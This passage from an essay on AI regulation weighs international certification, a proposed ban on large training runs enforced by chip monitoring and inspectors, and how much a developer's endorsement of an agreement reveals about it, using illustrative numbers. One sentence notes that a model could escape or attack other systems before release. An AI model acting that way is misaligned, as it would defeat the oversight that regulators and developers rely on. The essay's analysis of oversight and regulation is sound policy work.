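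The trade limits resemble those that drew countries into the Montreal Protocol, and they would give a government a reason to regulate a domestic company it might prefer to protect. But the Kimberley Process also lets its participants trade only with one another, and its certificates were only as reliable as the offices that issued them. An international certifier would need the power to investigate whether a national regulator's paperwork is accurate, and to withdraw certification without the offender's consent. Even with those powers, the import ban would be difficult to apply, because AI that helped to design a car or write its software leaves little trace in the finished car, much as a diamond's African origin becomes untraceable when an Antwerp dealer mixes parcels of stones. AI chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that few companies can make.

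The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has a far more restrictive plan based on chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training above 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a thousandth of the frontier compute that Sacks describes.

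To enforce a ban on large training runs, coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, to tell whether the owner was training a new model or only running an old one. The United States and China could also use their own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the inspectors completely. The coalition would restrict research into better algorithms too, because the ban would lose its effect if small runs became powerful enough.

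Under this plan, a company could not choose its inspector or outvote the governments. But the plan would mean giving up useful technology and risking the exposure of secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates some openings for authoritarian abuse and that the political will for it does not exist. It is close to the complete halt that Amodei rejects, so a frontier developer that endorsed it would be giving up its main business. That sacrifice would make the endorsement very informative, and it is also part of the reason an endorsement is unlikely.

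### What an endorsement does to the odds

Invented numbers can show how much to infer from an endorsement. Suppose that 30 per cent of proposed AI agreements are substantive and the rest are weak. Suppose also that developers endorse 40 per cent of the substantive ones and 80 per cent of the weak ones, because weak agreements require less of them. Out of 100 proposals, they endorse 12 substantive ones and 56 weak ones. The chance that an endorsed agreement is substantive is 12 out of 68, or about 18 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all proposals.

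An endorsement can still be good news, because it may help an agreement to pass. Suppose a proposal the developers have not been asked about has a 30 per cent chance of being substantive, and a 20 per cent chance of adoption whether it is weak or substantive. The chance that it is both adopted and substantive is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. An endorsed proposal has only an 18 per cent chance of being substantive, but if endorsement raises the chance of adoption to 50 per cent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.18, or about 9 per cent. The typical agreement is weaker, but the chance of getting a substantive one rises by half.

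This comparison would change if the developers had seen the text and refused to endorse it. Of the 32 proposals they decline to endorse, 18 (56 per cent) are substantive. If such a proposal still had a 20 per cent chance of adoption, the chance of a substantive agreement would be about 11 per cent, which is higher than with their support. The endorsed proposal would be more likely to produce a substantive agreement only if their refusal cut the chance of adoption below about 16 per cent. A legislature that can pass a law over the developers' objections therefore has less reason to bargain for their endorsement than one that cannot.

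Developers' support for a particular clause can be much more informative than their support for an agreement as a whole. Suppose 30 out of 100 proposed agreements are substantive and the other 70 are weak. If developers endorse a clause letting inspectors block a model in 30 per cent of the substantive agreements but only 5 per cent of the weak ones, they endorse it in an average of 9 substantive agreements and 3.5 weak ones. An agreement with that endorsement therefore has a 72 per cent chance of being substantive, up from 30 per cent.

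| What the developers endorse | How often, if substantive | How often, if weak | Chance that it is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement as a whole | 40% | 80% | 18% |
| Inspectors with blocking power | 30% | 5% | 72% |
| The same clause, when few expect it to pass | 30% | 20% | 39% |

The last row allows for endorsements that risk little for the endorser, as the diamond industry's in Dubai may have done. Amodei made his November proposal while Congress was deadlocked and the president opposed federal legislation, so its value as evidence probably lies between the last two rows. The endorsement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic put the same power into a bill and kept supporting it when a vote was near.

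### Clauses to watch

By this reasoning, the useful clauses are those that a company would resist if it did not expect to be bound. The clearest example is the power to block a model, but its value depends on the standard of proof. A regulator that can stop a model until the developer shows it is safe has far more power than one that must first prove an imminent catastrophe. The value of a blocking power also depends on whether it covers training and internal use, since a model can escape or attack other systems before it is released.

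The text should specify who appoints evaluators, who pays them and who can end their access. A developer that lets a public body make all these decisions gives up real control over its evaluators. A waiting period before an evaluator may join the company would answer part of Karpf's objection. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but only counting from when they complete their assessment. The deadline would be harder to delay if it ran from when they first found the danger.

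The duties should also fall on the companies that train the models. Industry has sometimes pressed for rules to fall instead on the businesses that use a general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a developer and a specialist firm that adapts its technology. It finds that weak safety standards for the specialist alone can leave the product less safe than no regulation, while suitable standards for both improve safety. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason for suspicion when a developer endorses strict rules for its customers.

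Finally, an agreement may give the companies benefits, such as relief from state laws or permission to coordinate without breaking antitrust law. These can be justified, but if they begin at once and audits can't start until someone writes the standards, the companies have a reason to let that work drag on, as chocolate makers did once the threat of a label had passed. A developer would have a reason to help inspections start if it accepted no relief from state law until outside inspectors were at work.
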